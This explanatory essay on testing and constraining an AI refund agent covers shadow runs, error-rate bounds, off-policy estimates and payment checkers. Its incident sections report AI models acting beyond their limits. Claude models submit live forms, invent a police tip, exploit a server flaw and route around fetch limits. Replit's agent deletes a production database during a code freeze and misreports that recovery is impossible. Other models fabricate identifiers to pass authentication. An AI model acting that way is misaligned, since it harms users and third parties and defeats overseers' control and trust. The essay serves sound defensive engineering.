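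In one of these tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in an online form and stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news report, the model had wrongly expected another confirmation page. If so, it may have been trying to obey. The instruction could work only if the model correctly guessed which click was final, and a refund agent could make the same mistake with a button labelled "Continue".

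An unreleased research model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government application form. The copy wouldn't open, so the model went to the real site and submitted the form there. The practice copy was the safeguard, but the model could still reach the real form when the copy failed. The shop would be in the same position if its mock payment service went down while the agent could still reach the real one.

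In a third test, on 18 July, a Claude model invented a sighting near the scene of an unsolved murder and submitted it through a website that collects tips for the Philadelphia police. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an American commentary piece, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was apparently "producing example content for the task". That explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason to keep proposals away from live forms, where one click can send the police an invented example as a real tip.

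Nobody noticed these actions quickly. The police said Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. A State Department official confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications to the live site of the department, which did not process them. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, but HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026. If the August 2025 date is right, about fourteen months passed before the company told the department.

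Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal. They come from a search for bad behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how often models disregard such instructions. But an agent that handles 400 requests a day must disregard them very rarely. If it was told not to pay but did so for one request in 1,000, it would still issue a refund about once every two and a half days.

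In response, Anthropic disabled live internet access for all internal evaluations in October, until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect this kind of behaviour. It had already done so for its cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Anthropic also built tools to detect and block unsafe actions on the web, which stopped all the reported cases in testing. It still kept the cut-off, which is sensible because tools that stop known cases may miss new ones.

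Cutting off the whole internet deprives Anthropic of the real inputs that made those tests useful, but a narrower restriction would be difficult because agents read from the web and write to it through the same channel. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis when a university's online tool returned an error. ITmedia reports that the model found a script on the site that could fetch files from the server, used it to read the server's code, and discovered a flaw that made the server run its input as commands, then ran its calculation there. Until the last stage, it had only been fetching files. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its fetching tool. These services store the addresses they shorten, so even a tool meant only for fetching pages can leave a record on somebody else's server.

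The refund shop has an easier task than Anthropic because it owns the database its agent reads. It can issue a read-only credential that the database enforces, so it doesn't need to judge the purpose of each request.

### Taking the write tools away

GitHub's staged workflows and read-only planning agents limit what the agent can do, which makes them a better model for shadow mode than an instruction to only propose. GitHub considers staging sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision, because maintainers can read the proposals and compare alternatives.

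If two refund requests for the same order arrive together, a preview may show two sensible refunds without revealing that the payment code would issue both. The next step in GitHub's sequence, trial writes outside production, can expose such faults. The shop could send these writes to its payment provider's test account, which holds no money. GitHub wants the target to stay small and temporary so that it doesn't become a second system that people depend on. Its example also uses separate repositories for live events and people's trusted decisions, for predictions and corrections, and for the trial writes.

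The guidance doesn't specify what blocks writes during staging, so a team that adopts it should check whether the workflow lacks write permission or is only configured not to write.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a programming agent that can overwrite files and run any command on a developer's computer. In plan mode, the agent has only read-only tools. A language model uses a tool by producing its name and arguments, guided by a description that the surrounding software supplies, and in this mode OpenDev leaves out the descriptions of the write tools. Similarly, each subagent, a helper that takes on part of a task, is given descriptions of only the tools on its own list. If a developer forgets to specify a list, the subagent gets a default set of safe tools.

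Bui doesn't rely on restricted tool lists alone. OpenDev has five layers of protection: written rules in the prompt, restricted tool lists, an approval system, checks inside the tools, and scripts that let users block a call. The paper also describes "instruction fade-out", in which instructions lose their influence over a long session. OpenDev counters this by inserting reminders at the points where the agent makes decisions. A shadow trial that runs for weeks would have the same problem if it depended on a prompt.

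Hiding a tool from the model is still weaker than removing it. OpenDev's subagents share one registry of tools, so the write tools remain in the program even when a subagent can't see them. A shop that copies the design should make the program refuse any call to a tool outside the allowed list, in case the model guesses a name or a bug restores a description. It should also keep the payment credential off the machine, so that a refund call that gets through by mistake fails with an error.

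The shop also has to decide what the software should tell the agent after it proposes a refund. If the reply is "refund paid", the agent will base its next actions on a payment that never happened. If the reply is "recorded, not carried out", the agent may look for another way to pay. When a request needs only one decision, the simplest option is to end the run as soon as the agent makes its proposal, but requests that need several decisions are harder to handle.

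### Outcomes that nobody observes

Shadow mode is better at testing predictions than actions. A model's prediction doesn't affect whether a child's kidney is blocked, so a silent trial can check the prediction once clinicians know the answer. But clinicians may never order the confirming test for a patient they don't suspect of having the disease.

Driving software can run in shadow mode while a person drives. If it predicts that the car ahead will change lanes, the log shows a few seconds later whether the prediction was right. But if the software would have braked and the driver didn't, the log shows only what happened without braking. If the car got through safely, that suggests braking was unnecessary, though the driver may have been lucky. The log also can't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time if the driver had braked.

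The refund agent's proposals are mostly of this second kind. Suppose that on one day it would have refused 20 claims that staff paid, at an average of 40 euros. If all 20 customers had accepted the refusal, the shop would have saved 800 euros. If they had all disputed the charge with their banks and won, the shop would have paid the 800 euros anyway, and if the bank charged 20 euros per dispute, it would have lost a further 400 euros. The log can't show where in this range the result would have fallen, and the range doesn't include sales lost from customers who never come back. A longer trial would add more such claims, but the effect of refusing each one would still be uncertain, from a saving of 40 euros to a loss of 20.

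Differences between clerks can narrow the range a little. If a strict clerk refused similar claims, the shop can look at how those customers responded. But the comparison is only reliable to the extent that the claims are similar, and the clerk may have refused because of something the customer said on the phone that wasn't recorded in the file.

People would also react to the agent itself. If it answers within seconds, even at three in the morning, customers might find refunds easy and ask for more of them. Fraudsters may discover which kind of photograph it accepts and tell others. In shadow mode none of them knows that the agent exists, so the log can't contain their reactions. In *Shadow mode deployments*, the team accordingly used shadow mode to test whether its classifiers gave precise answers, and left their effect on customers to a later experiment in which some customers would receive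 the answers. The post also mentions fields where such experiments are hard to justify, such as fraud monitoring, where cases are few and each matters a great deal. Shadow results may be the best evidence available there before going live, even without those reactions.

### A refund in four steps

When a task takes several steps, the problem with one decision affects everything after it. Suppose a customer receives a 120-euro lamp with a cracked shade. The clerk handles the case, and the agent proposes an action after each message.

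| Step | The customer | The clerk | The agent's proposal | Use as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports the crack and wants the money back | Asks for a photo | Ask for a photo | A genuine match |
| 2 | Sends a photo of a small crack | Offers 40 euros and lets the customer keep the lamp | Refund 120 euros once the lamp comes back | A genuine disagreement, which a reviewer can judge |
| 3 | Accepts the 40 euros | Pays 40 euros | Pay 40 euros | None for the agent's own plan, because the customer is answering the clerk's offer |
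| 4 | Thanks the shop | Closes the case | Close the case | None for the agent's own plan |

An accurate record of this case has one match, one disagreement and two unscored steps, because the agent's plan and the clerk's diverged at step 2. A program that only compares the two columns of decisions will report three matches out of four, or 75 per cent. Had the agent been in charge, the customer would have had to pack up the lamp and post it, and might have refused. The parcel might have gone missing or contained a different lamp. None of this happened, so the later matches don't show how the agent would have dealt with it.

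The shop has two reasonable ways to continue after the split. It can replace the agent's proposal with the clerk's actual decision in the case history, then ask the agent for the next step. This shows how well the agent takes over a case from a clerk, which is useful if the shop plans to hand over cases halfway. The shop can also let a simulated customer respond to the agent's own proposal. From then on the agent is in training mode, and the result is only as good as the simulated customer. In both cases, the log should mark the step where the split occurred, so that nobody later adds these results to the ordinary matches.

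Shadow mode can test few long tasks from start to finish. If the agent departs from the clerk's course with probability *d* at each step, and the steps are independent, the two are still on the same course after *k* steps with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*. With a 10 per cent chance of departure at each step, that is 59 per cent of cases after five steps, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty. Real steps aren't independent, which also biases the results. The cases in which the agent and clerk stay on the same course for twenty steps are probably the routine ones, so good results from late steps come mostly from easy requests.

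This problem is especially severe in driving, because steering is a continuous series of small decisions. In shadow mode, the person at the wheel keeps the car in its lane, even when the software would have let it drift towards the kerb. Every decision the software proposes therefore starts from a position the driver has chosen. The software can agree with careful drivers for thousands of hours without ever having to recover from its own error. To test whether it can recover, developers have to put it in a bad position deliberately, in a simulator or on a closed track.

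## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to go live

After a shadow run, someone at the shop has to decide whether the log justifies letting the agent pay customers. Before the run starts, the shop should write down what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, even honest people who have waited weeks for a result will be tempted to adjust the standard to fit it. Suppose the shop requires 2,995 decisions in a row without a serious error, and restarts the count after each error. An agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 decisions, the rate the shop wants to rule out, would still pass after about 48 days on average.

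### What the criteria should cover

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies this rule to agents that can alter their own behaviour. Developers write the acceptance tests for a new capability before they build it, so neither they nor the agent can pick a target that the finished version already meets. Before the system goes live, Soni also sets a false-alarm budget and time limits for escalating problems, so that the system can fail on its operating record. All the results come from Soni's own tests, which Soni acknowledges is a weakness.

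The refund shop needs at least four criteria. The thresholds here are only examples.

| Subject | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions, with 95 per cent confidence | Reviewed shadow proposals |
| Rare case types | The same bound for each type that could do serious harm | A longer shadow run, with simulated cases as weaker support |
| Faults | No double payment in 1,000 simulated failures of the payment service | The simulator |
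| Staff readiness | When the agent stops without warning, clerks clear the day's 400 requests by the next evening | A drill |

The shop also has to define a serious error, for example paying more than 100 euros against the refund policy or refusing money a customer is legally entitled to. The drill is easy to pass during the shadow run because the clerks still decide every case, so it is informative only if the shop runs it with the number of clerks it plans to keep after going live.

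Rare case types need their own criterion because an average can hide poor results on them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers overall but 4 per cent more in Austin, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. A difference as small as 4 per cent may be chance, but the overall figure would also have hidden a large one.

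An average can also improve while the worst errors get worse. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) describes a safeguard against this in software that forecasts temperatures, pressures and flows in an experimental reactor-cooling loop. A new forecasting model replaces the current one only if it lowers the average error without worsening the largest errors or exceeding the warning level more often. By the same rule, the shop would reject a version of the agent that gets more small refunds right but wrongly refuses more large ones.

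No list of criteria will cover everything. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for, and they also found unsafe situations that nobody had known about. The shop should therefore be free to tighten its criteria during a run, but never to loosen them.

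### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose the agent makes a serious error with probability *p* on each decision, independently of the others. It gets one decision right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The shop wants a run so long that an agent with an unacceptable error rate would rarely get through it cleanly. If "rarely" means at most 5 per cent of the time, then

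(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

After *n* clean decisions, the shop can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below *p*. This means that the test would wrongly pass an agent with error rate *p* at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this agent's error rate is below *p*, because that chance also depends on what the shop knew about the agent beforehand.

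| What the shop wants to show | Decisions needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7.5 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 75 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 for a case type that makes up 5 per cent of traffic | 2,995 of that type | 150 |
| Below 1 in 1,000, with one observed error | About 4,740 | 12 |
| Below 1 in 1,000, with reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors | About 3,740 | 9.4 |

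At 400 decisions a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 146 serious errors a year, and 1 in 10,000 means about 15. The shop should choose between these rates based on how many such errors it could correct. It also chooses the confidence level. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 clean decisions at 99 per cent confidence, but only 693 at 50 per cent.

The days in the table assume that someone checks every decision. At five minutes each, 2,995 checks take about 250 hours, so a shortage of reviewers will probably delay the shop more than a shortage of requests.

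A good agent can fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would make at least one serious error in 26 per cent of runs of 2,995 decisions. The shop therefore has to decide in advance what happens after an error. If it plans to check 4,740 decisions and allow one error, the risk of passing an agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 stays at 5 per cent. If it plans for 2,995 and extends the run to 4,740 only when one error turns up, the risk rises to about 7.6 per cent, because the agent has two chances to pass.

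### What could make the bound wrong

The formula treats every decision as a separate test, but refund requests often arrive in groups. If a bad batch of lamps leads to 200 nearly identical complaints, an agent that handles the first one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly. If all the requests came in groups of ten similar ones, 2,995 decisions would count as only about 300 independent ones, and the bound would weaken from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The shop can allow for this by counting each group as one decision.

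The formula also assumes that future conditions will resemble those during the run. A run of 7.5 days in March includes no Christmas returns and possibly no month-end, so the shop should continue the run through at least one full business cycle, even after it has enough decisions. A system that looked good beforehand can perform much worse when conditions change. Lim and colleagues compared seven kinds of forecasting model on stored records and chose the best, which had an average error of 2.91. Its error rose to 7.06 on two new experiments, one with an added cooling path and one with an unfamiliar schedule of power and flow. The stored records included the model's training data, which lowers the first figure, but the model also exceeded the warning level 56.8 per cent of the time in the new conditions.

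Finally, the formula assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch 80 per cent, an agent that makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 cases appears to make one in every 1,250, which is why the requirement rises to about 3,740. The shop can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors among the cases. If reviewers find 40 of 50, the rate is about 80 per cent, though real errors may be harder to spot.

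### When observation can't settle the matter

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the same zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

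That is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes that nobody dies. The same fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars cause 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, if they do. Even this calculation treats the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The distances are so long because deaths are rare. For reported injuries, the easiest version would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the fleet could drive in two months.

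The refund shop would also need much more evidence to prove that the agent is better than its clerks. If clerks make a serious error in 1 of 500 decisions and the agent makes 20 per cent fewer such errors, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 62,000 decisions, or 155 days.

A short test can still be enough to reject a bad system, without millions of miles of driving. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

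Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo has almost reached the report's first figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, all of them in live service. Over that distance, the company counts 95 per cent fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had. Clubic says Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The result is strong evidence, though Waymo made the comparison itself, and it came too late to inform the original decision on whether the cars should carry passengers. Waymo calls the data retrospective and judges readiness by a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

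For some possible errors at the shop, the acceptable rate is also too low to confirm by observation. If the agent might send one customer's bank details to another, the shop may want that to happen less than once in a million decisions. Confirming that rate would take about 20 years of observation, so keeping bank details away from the agent is more practical.

### Estimating results from past decisions

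Where clerks treated similar claims differently, the shop can go beyond comparing a few customers' reactions and calculate an estimate of how the agent's choices would have turned out. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. A policy here means a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use a standard formula:

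*V* = (1/*N*) × Σ [new(*Aᵢ* | *Xᵢ*) / old(*Aᵢ* | *Xᵢ*)] × *Rᵢ*

*N* is the number of logged cases. For case *i*, *Xᵢ* is what the clerk knew, *Aᵢ* is what the clerk did, and *Rᵢ* is the result. The two probabilities are how often the agent (new) and the clerks (old) would choose that action in such a case. The formula gives more weight to actions the agent would take more often than the clerks did.

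Suppose the shop has 1,000 past claims for slightly damaged goods. Clerks offered 800 customers a full refund, and 760 accepted without complaint. They offered the other 200 a partial refund, and 150 accepted. The agent would offer a partial refund 60 per cent of the time. Each full refund therefore gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each partial refund gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimated acceptance rate under the agent is (760 × 0.5 + 150 × 3)/1,000, or 83 per cent, compared with 91 per cent under the clerks.

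The method fails when the agent would do something the clerks never did. Suppose it would refuse 20 per cent of these claims, pay 40 per cent in full and pay 40 per cent in part, but no clerk ever refused one. The formula then adds nothing for refusals and gives 68 per cent acceptance, as if every refused customer had complained. The true figure could be anywhere from 68 to 88 per cent. If the shop had counted complaints instead, the same gap would have biased the result in the agent's favour. The formula would give 12 per cent, as if no refused customer had complained, when the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 32 per cent. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the general rule that the bias equals the expected result of the missing actions, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it.

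Fixed rules often leave gaps in the logs. A shop that automatically pays every claim below 10 euros has no record of how customers react when such a claim is refused. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) proposes an estimator meant to work even with such logs. It has to infer the missing reactions from other cases, though, and the shop would need a reason to believe that those cases are similar.

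Actions that clerks rarely took are also a problem. If they refused 1 per cent of claims and the agent would refuse 20 per cent, each logged refusal counts twenty times, and a few unusual customers can determine the result. The formula also assumes that nothing unrecorded, such as a phone call, influenced both the decision and the reaction.

Douglas and colleagues avoid the last problem by having software choose among the possible actions at random, with known probabilities. The shop could do this where its policy allows either of two answers, such as a full or a partial refund for a scratch. But that would mean experimenting on its customers, and few shops would want to defend a random refusal.

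### The case for a small live trial

If the shop has to experiment on customers anyway, it could let the agent decide some real cases. If the agent handled 5 per cent of requests, it would decide 600 in 30 days, enough to distinguish a complaint rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent. The shop would also learn how customers and fraudsters react to the agent, which a shadow run can't show.

Kalra and Paddock suggest that pilot studies may be an essential step before widespread use, since some uncertainty will remain after every other kind of test. They also point out that if a system is better than the people it would replace, each month of delay leaves the public with worse decisions. Waymo's record supports the case for starting early, because nobody could have collected it without going live.

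The main argument against an early trial is that the shop would learn little about rare errors. After 600 decisions without a serious error, it can only say that the rate is below about 1 in 200. A trial at 20 requests a day would take 150 days to reach the 1-in-1,000 bound that a shadow run can reach in 7.5, and any errors would affect real customers. Some results also arrive late, because a customer may not dispute a refusal for weeks. And if the trial's easy cases go well, the shop may be tempted to extend it to harder ones without any further decision.

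A theoretical result from Douglas and colleagues seems to weaken the case further. Data from past decisions can give a more precise estimate of a new policy's value than running the new policy itself, if the logging probabilities were well chosen. But the ideal probabilities depend on how likely each action is to succeed, which is what the shop is trying to find out.

On balance, a small trial makes sense once the agent has met the criterion for serious errors in shadow mode, provided that the shop can limit and repair the damage. The shop should choose requests at random within the permitted case types, because results from easy cases don't carry over to hard ones. With a daily limit of 250 euros, the agent could pay out at most 7,500 euros over the 30 days. That limit doesn't protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. Sending every refusal to a clerk would protect them, but then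 the trial couldn't show how customers react to the agent's refusals. A reasonable compromise is to cap the number of refusals per day and let each refused customer appeal to a clerk. A live trial is much harder to justify as a way to learn about errors that nobody can undo, such as a leak of bank details.

### Evidence belongs to one version

All this evidence is about one combination of model, instructions and tools. Changing any of these can change the error rate, and the old results can't show by how much. Soni reruns every acceptance test after each change, including those for older capabilities. This is practical for automatic tests in a simulator, but a shadow run takes weeks, so the shop needs to decide which changes justify a new one.

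| Change | What the shop should repeat |
|---|---|
| A different language model, or an update by its supplier | Everything |
| New wording in the prompt or the refund policy | Everything, because a sentence about broken goods may also affect late parcels |
| A new tool or a wider permission | Everything, with added tests of how the tool can fail |
| A lower limit in the payment system | The simulator tests, because the agent may react badly to rejected payments |
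| A new product line | A shadow run on the requests it brings |
| A repair to the log or dashboard | A check that the agent's inputs and proposals are unchanged |

In Soni's system, a rule change that tightens the agent's restrictions can take effect automatically after passing the tests, while one that loosens them needs a person's approval. This works well for limits on what the agent may do, but less well for how it judges refunds, since a stricter agent may refuse customers who are owed money.

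A newer version isn't necessarily better. Lim and colleagues tested a set-up they call "Shadow", in which the software regularly trained possible replacements in the background. This reduced the average error only from 7.06 to 6.96. The set-up with the lowest average error, 5.72, combined this retraining with a group of AI agents that reviewed each step, while final decisions on replacements followed fixed rules. Two experiments with three repetitions each are too few to show which of the adaptive set-ups is best.

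Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If the shop tries twenty versions that all make a serious error once in 1,000 decisions, on average one of them will get through 2,995 decisions without making one. The shop should keep a record of failed versions and require a longer run after several failures. Reusing the same stored requests has a similar effect, because developers gradually fit the agent to them. Soni's system does not adopt a change when only old tests support it.

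Frequent changes to the agent limit how low a serious-error rate the shop can prove. If it rewrites the prompt every 30 days, no version will make more than 12,000 decisions, and even with a perfect record the shop can't show a rate below about 1 in 4,000. To prove a lower rate, it would have to leave the agent unchanged for longer. A supplier that updates its model without notice can also interrupt the count, so the shop should use a fixed model version where the supplier offers one.

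## Enforcing invariants in live mode

An agent that meets the shop's standard of evidence can still make serious errors, and nobody can predict which decisions will be wrong. The shop therefore needs limits that hold for every decision.

In live mode, invariants are enforced by a checker, a separate program between the agent and the payment system. The agent sends the checker a proposed refund, and the checker passes it on, alters it or refuses it before any money moves. If the agent proposes 250 euros and the limit is 200, it is better for the checker to refuse and send the case to a clerk than to cut the refund to 200, because a customer who is owed 250 would then receive too little. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that altering actions doesn't let a checker enforce any rule that it couldn't enforce by refusing them, although it can let the agent finish more of its work.

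### Closing the other routes

A checker is useful only if every action has to pass through it. In Soni's system, anything that can act on the world does so only when given a signed, single-use token, which the checker issues to permit one particular action. A forgotten script connected to the shop's payment system couldn't pay anyone, because it would have no token.

It is easy to check one tool and miss others that can break the same rule. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a checker for a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations and may send casualty records only to approved places. They found that three of the agent's tools could put a record in a forbidden place without passing the location check, for example by replicating it there instead of sending it. They fixed these gaps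 and added an automatic test that tries to misplace a record with every tool that can place one. The refund agent could likewise get around a limit on refunds by issuing a voucher or lowering the price of an order, so the shop should test every tool that moves value.

The agent must also be unable to invent the facts the checker relies on. Kekatos and colleagues' agent could grant itself the authority to release a record and then release it. They now count an approval only if it comes from someone other than the agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that language models have made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a checker that accepts facts only from actual tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. The shop should be stricter, because its users are the people asking for money. If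 a customer writes that the lamp is on its way back, the checker should wait for the carrier's record to confirm this.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted data from a live database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, had been trying the agent in a 12-day experiment, according to NDTV. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent deleted the data during a code freeze, an order to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

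Masad also promised to change the freeze so that the command would "actually stick", as Tom's Hardware puts it. This suggests that the freeze had until then been only an instruction to the agent. The other fixes Fortune (2025) lists are automatic separation of development and production databases, better ways to restore lost data, and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases matters most for prevention because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction.

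If the shop's manager adds "no refunds until Monday" to the agent's prompt, the shop has the same weakness. To enforce the freeze, the manager should set the daily refund limit to zero in the payment system. The shop should also test its own recovery procedure. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

### The safe-set rule

An agent that issues refunds can always stop spending, because refusing a refund leaves the day's total unchanged. A moving car can't stop immediately, so its checker has to predict further ahead.

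Let *S* be a set of states, and let Next(*s*, *a*) be all the states that could follow if the system takes action *a* in state *s*. The rule is:

Allow *a* in state *s* only if Next(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *S*.

For the rule to work, *S* has to meet two conditions:

1. Every state in *S* satisfies the invariant.
2. Every state *s* in *S* offers a fallback action *f* such that Next(*s*, *f*) ⊆ *S*.

If the system starts in *S*, every action that the checker allows keeps it there. When the checker refuses an action, the fallback keeps it there too. The invariant therefore holds for as long as the system runs.

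Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards the end of a road, and the invariant is that it stays on the road. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The checker examines the car's plan every tenth of a second, during which the car covers 2 metres. *S* contains every combination of speed *v* and distance *d* to the end of the road for which *d* ≥ *v*²/(2 × 8), and the fallback is full braking.

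| Distance left | If the car keeps its speed for 0.1 seconds | Checking only that the next state is on the road | Safe-set rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m | 26 m left | Allow | Allow |
| 26 m | 24 m left | Allow | Refuse; the car brakes and stops 1 m before the end |
| 10 m | 8 m left | Allow | The car never gets here at this speed |
| 1 m | Off the road | Refuse, but the car leaves the road at about 70 km/h even with full braking | The car never gets here at this speed |

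With 24 metres left, the car is still on the road and the invariant holds, but no action can prevent a later violation. A checker that evaluates only the next state can't distinguish this position from a safe one.

How well the rule works depends on the list of possible next states. If the road might be wet and the brakes only half as effective, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a checker set for 25 will let it brake too late. But if the checker always allows for ice, the car will drive very slowly even when the road is dry.

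### Simplex and shielding

In the Simplex architecture, a long-established design in control engineering, a complex controller runs the machine while a simple, trusted one stands by as the fallback. The complex controller may be new or too complicated to verify. A monitor hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the safe set, the region from which the simple controller can recover. The simple controller only has to keep the machine safe, even if it does the job poorly, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify. In the shop, a fixed rule could take over from a misbehaving agent, paying undisputed claims below 10 euros and sending all others to clerks.

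Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Ray traces it to work by Bloem and colleagues in 2015 and Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018. A shield checks each action the learned system chooses and intervenes only when that action would be unsafe. These shields require a program that can determine exactly whether a state is safe, and a finite model of the environment. A robot in a mapped warehouse may come close to meeting these requirements, but an agent that writes emails doesn't, because the number of possible emails is unlimited and no exact test can decide whether one is misleading.

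### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 an automated test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that worked when a person drove, but switching to automated mode turned them off. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the American accident investigators' report, gives two reasons for this. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems.

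Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and every change discarded the record of her movement. As a result, it didn't identify the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had capped the system's braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. When the system identified the emergency, the car had already left any safe set that relied on this braking.

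The system then held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. The human operator was the intended fallback, but she got no warning during that second. She had been looking down and turned back to the road about a second before impact. Records show that her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

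Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed to work. Even so, they are good evidence that Uber had switched off a valuable protection. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and set priorities between the two braking systems so that Volvo's could stay on. It had also removed the one-second delay.

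The shop could make the same mistake if its fraud filter exempts automated payments to avoid duplicate alerts. Before going live, the shop should list every protection that applies when a clerk pays a refund and test whether each one still works when the agent pays.

### Ten workers and one limit

A limit can fail even when every individual check is correct. Suppose the agent has paid out 4,800 euros so far today and runs as ten parallel workers, each with a 200-euro refund to pay. All ten query the checker at the same moment, and for each one it reads the total, adds 200 and gets 5,000, which is within the daily limit. All ten then pay, and the total reaches 6,800 euros.

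The error occurs because several workers can read the same total before any of them pays. To prevent this, the checker has to reserve the money in one indivisible step. The database adds 200 to the total only if the result is at most 5,000, and no other worker can read or change the total during that step. The first worker gets the last 200 euros, and the checker refuses the other nine.

The invariant is now that paid and reserved money together never exceed 5,000 euros. If a payment definitely fails, the checker can release the reservation. If the payment provider doesn't respond, the checker has to keep the reservation until somebody finds out whether the money moved. When many payments go unanswered, this will block some refunds that the shop could have afforded, but releasing a reservation too early could break the limit.

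The shop also has to word its limits carefully. "5,000 euros per day" allows the agent to pay 5,000 euros at 23:59 and another 5,000 two minutes later, so a limit on any 24-hour period is safer. The time has to come from a clock that the agent can't set, or the agent could date a refund to a day when it hadn't reached the limit. A limit of 200 euros per refund doesn't prevent the agent from settling a 600-euro claim in three payments, so the checker should add up all the refunds for an order.

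This last rule requires the checker to keep track of earlier actions. Kekatos and colleagues compared their checker with a simpler one that judged each action on its own. On nine attacks and nine legitimate tasks, the simpler one let two thirds of the attacks succeed and wrongly interfered with a third of the legitimate tasks. It couldn't detect an attack spread over several steps or that someone had already authorised a release.

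### Checking a model of the checker

Timing errors are hard to find by testing because they may appear only when two workers act within the same millisecond. Model checking is a better way to look for them because a program works through every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. In a model of the shop with two workers and 4,800 euros spent, it would find the error in four steps. Both workers read 4,800, then both pay, and the total is 5,200.

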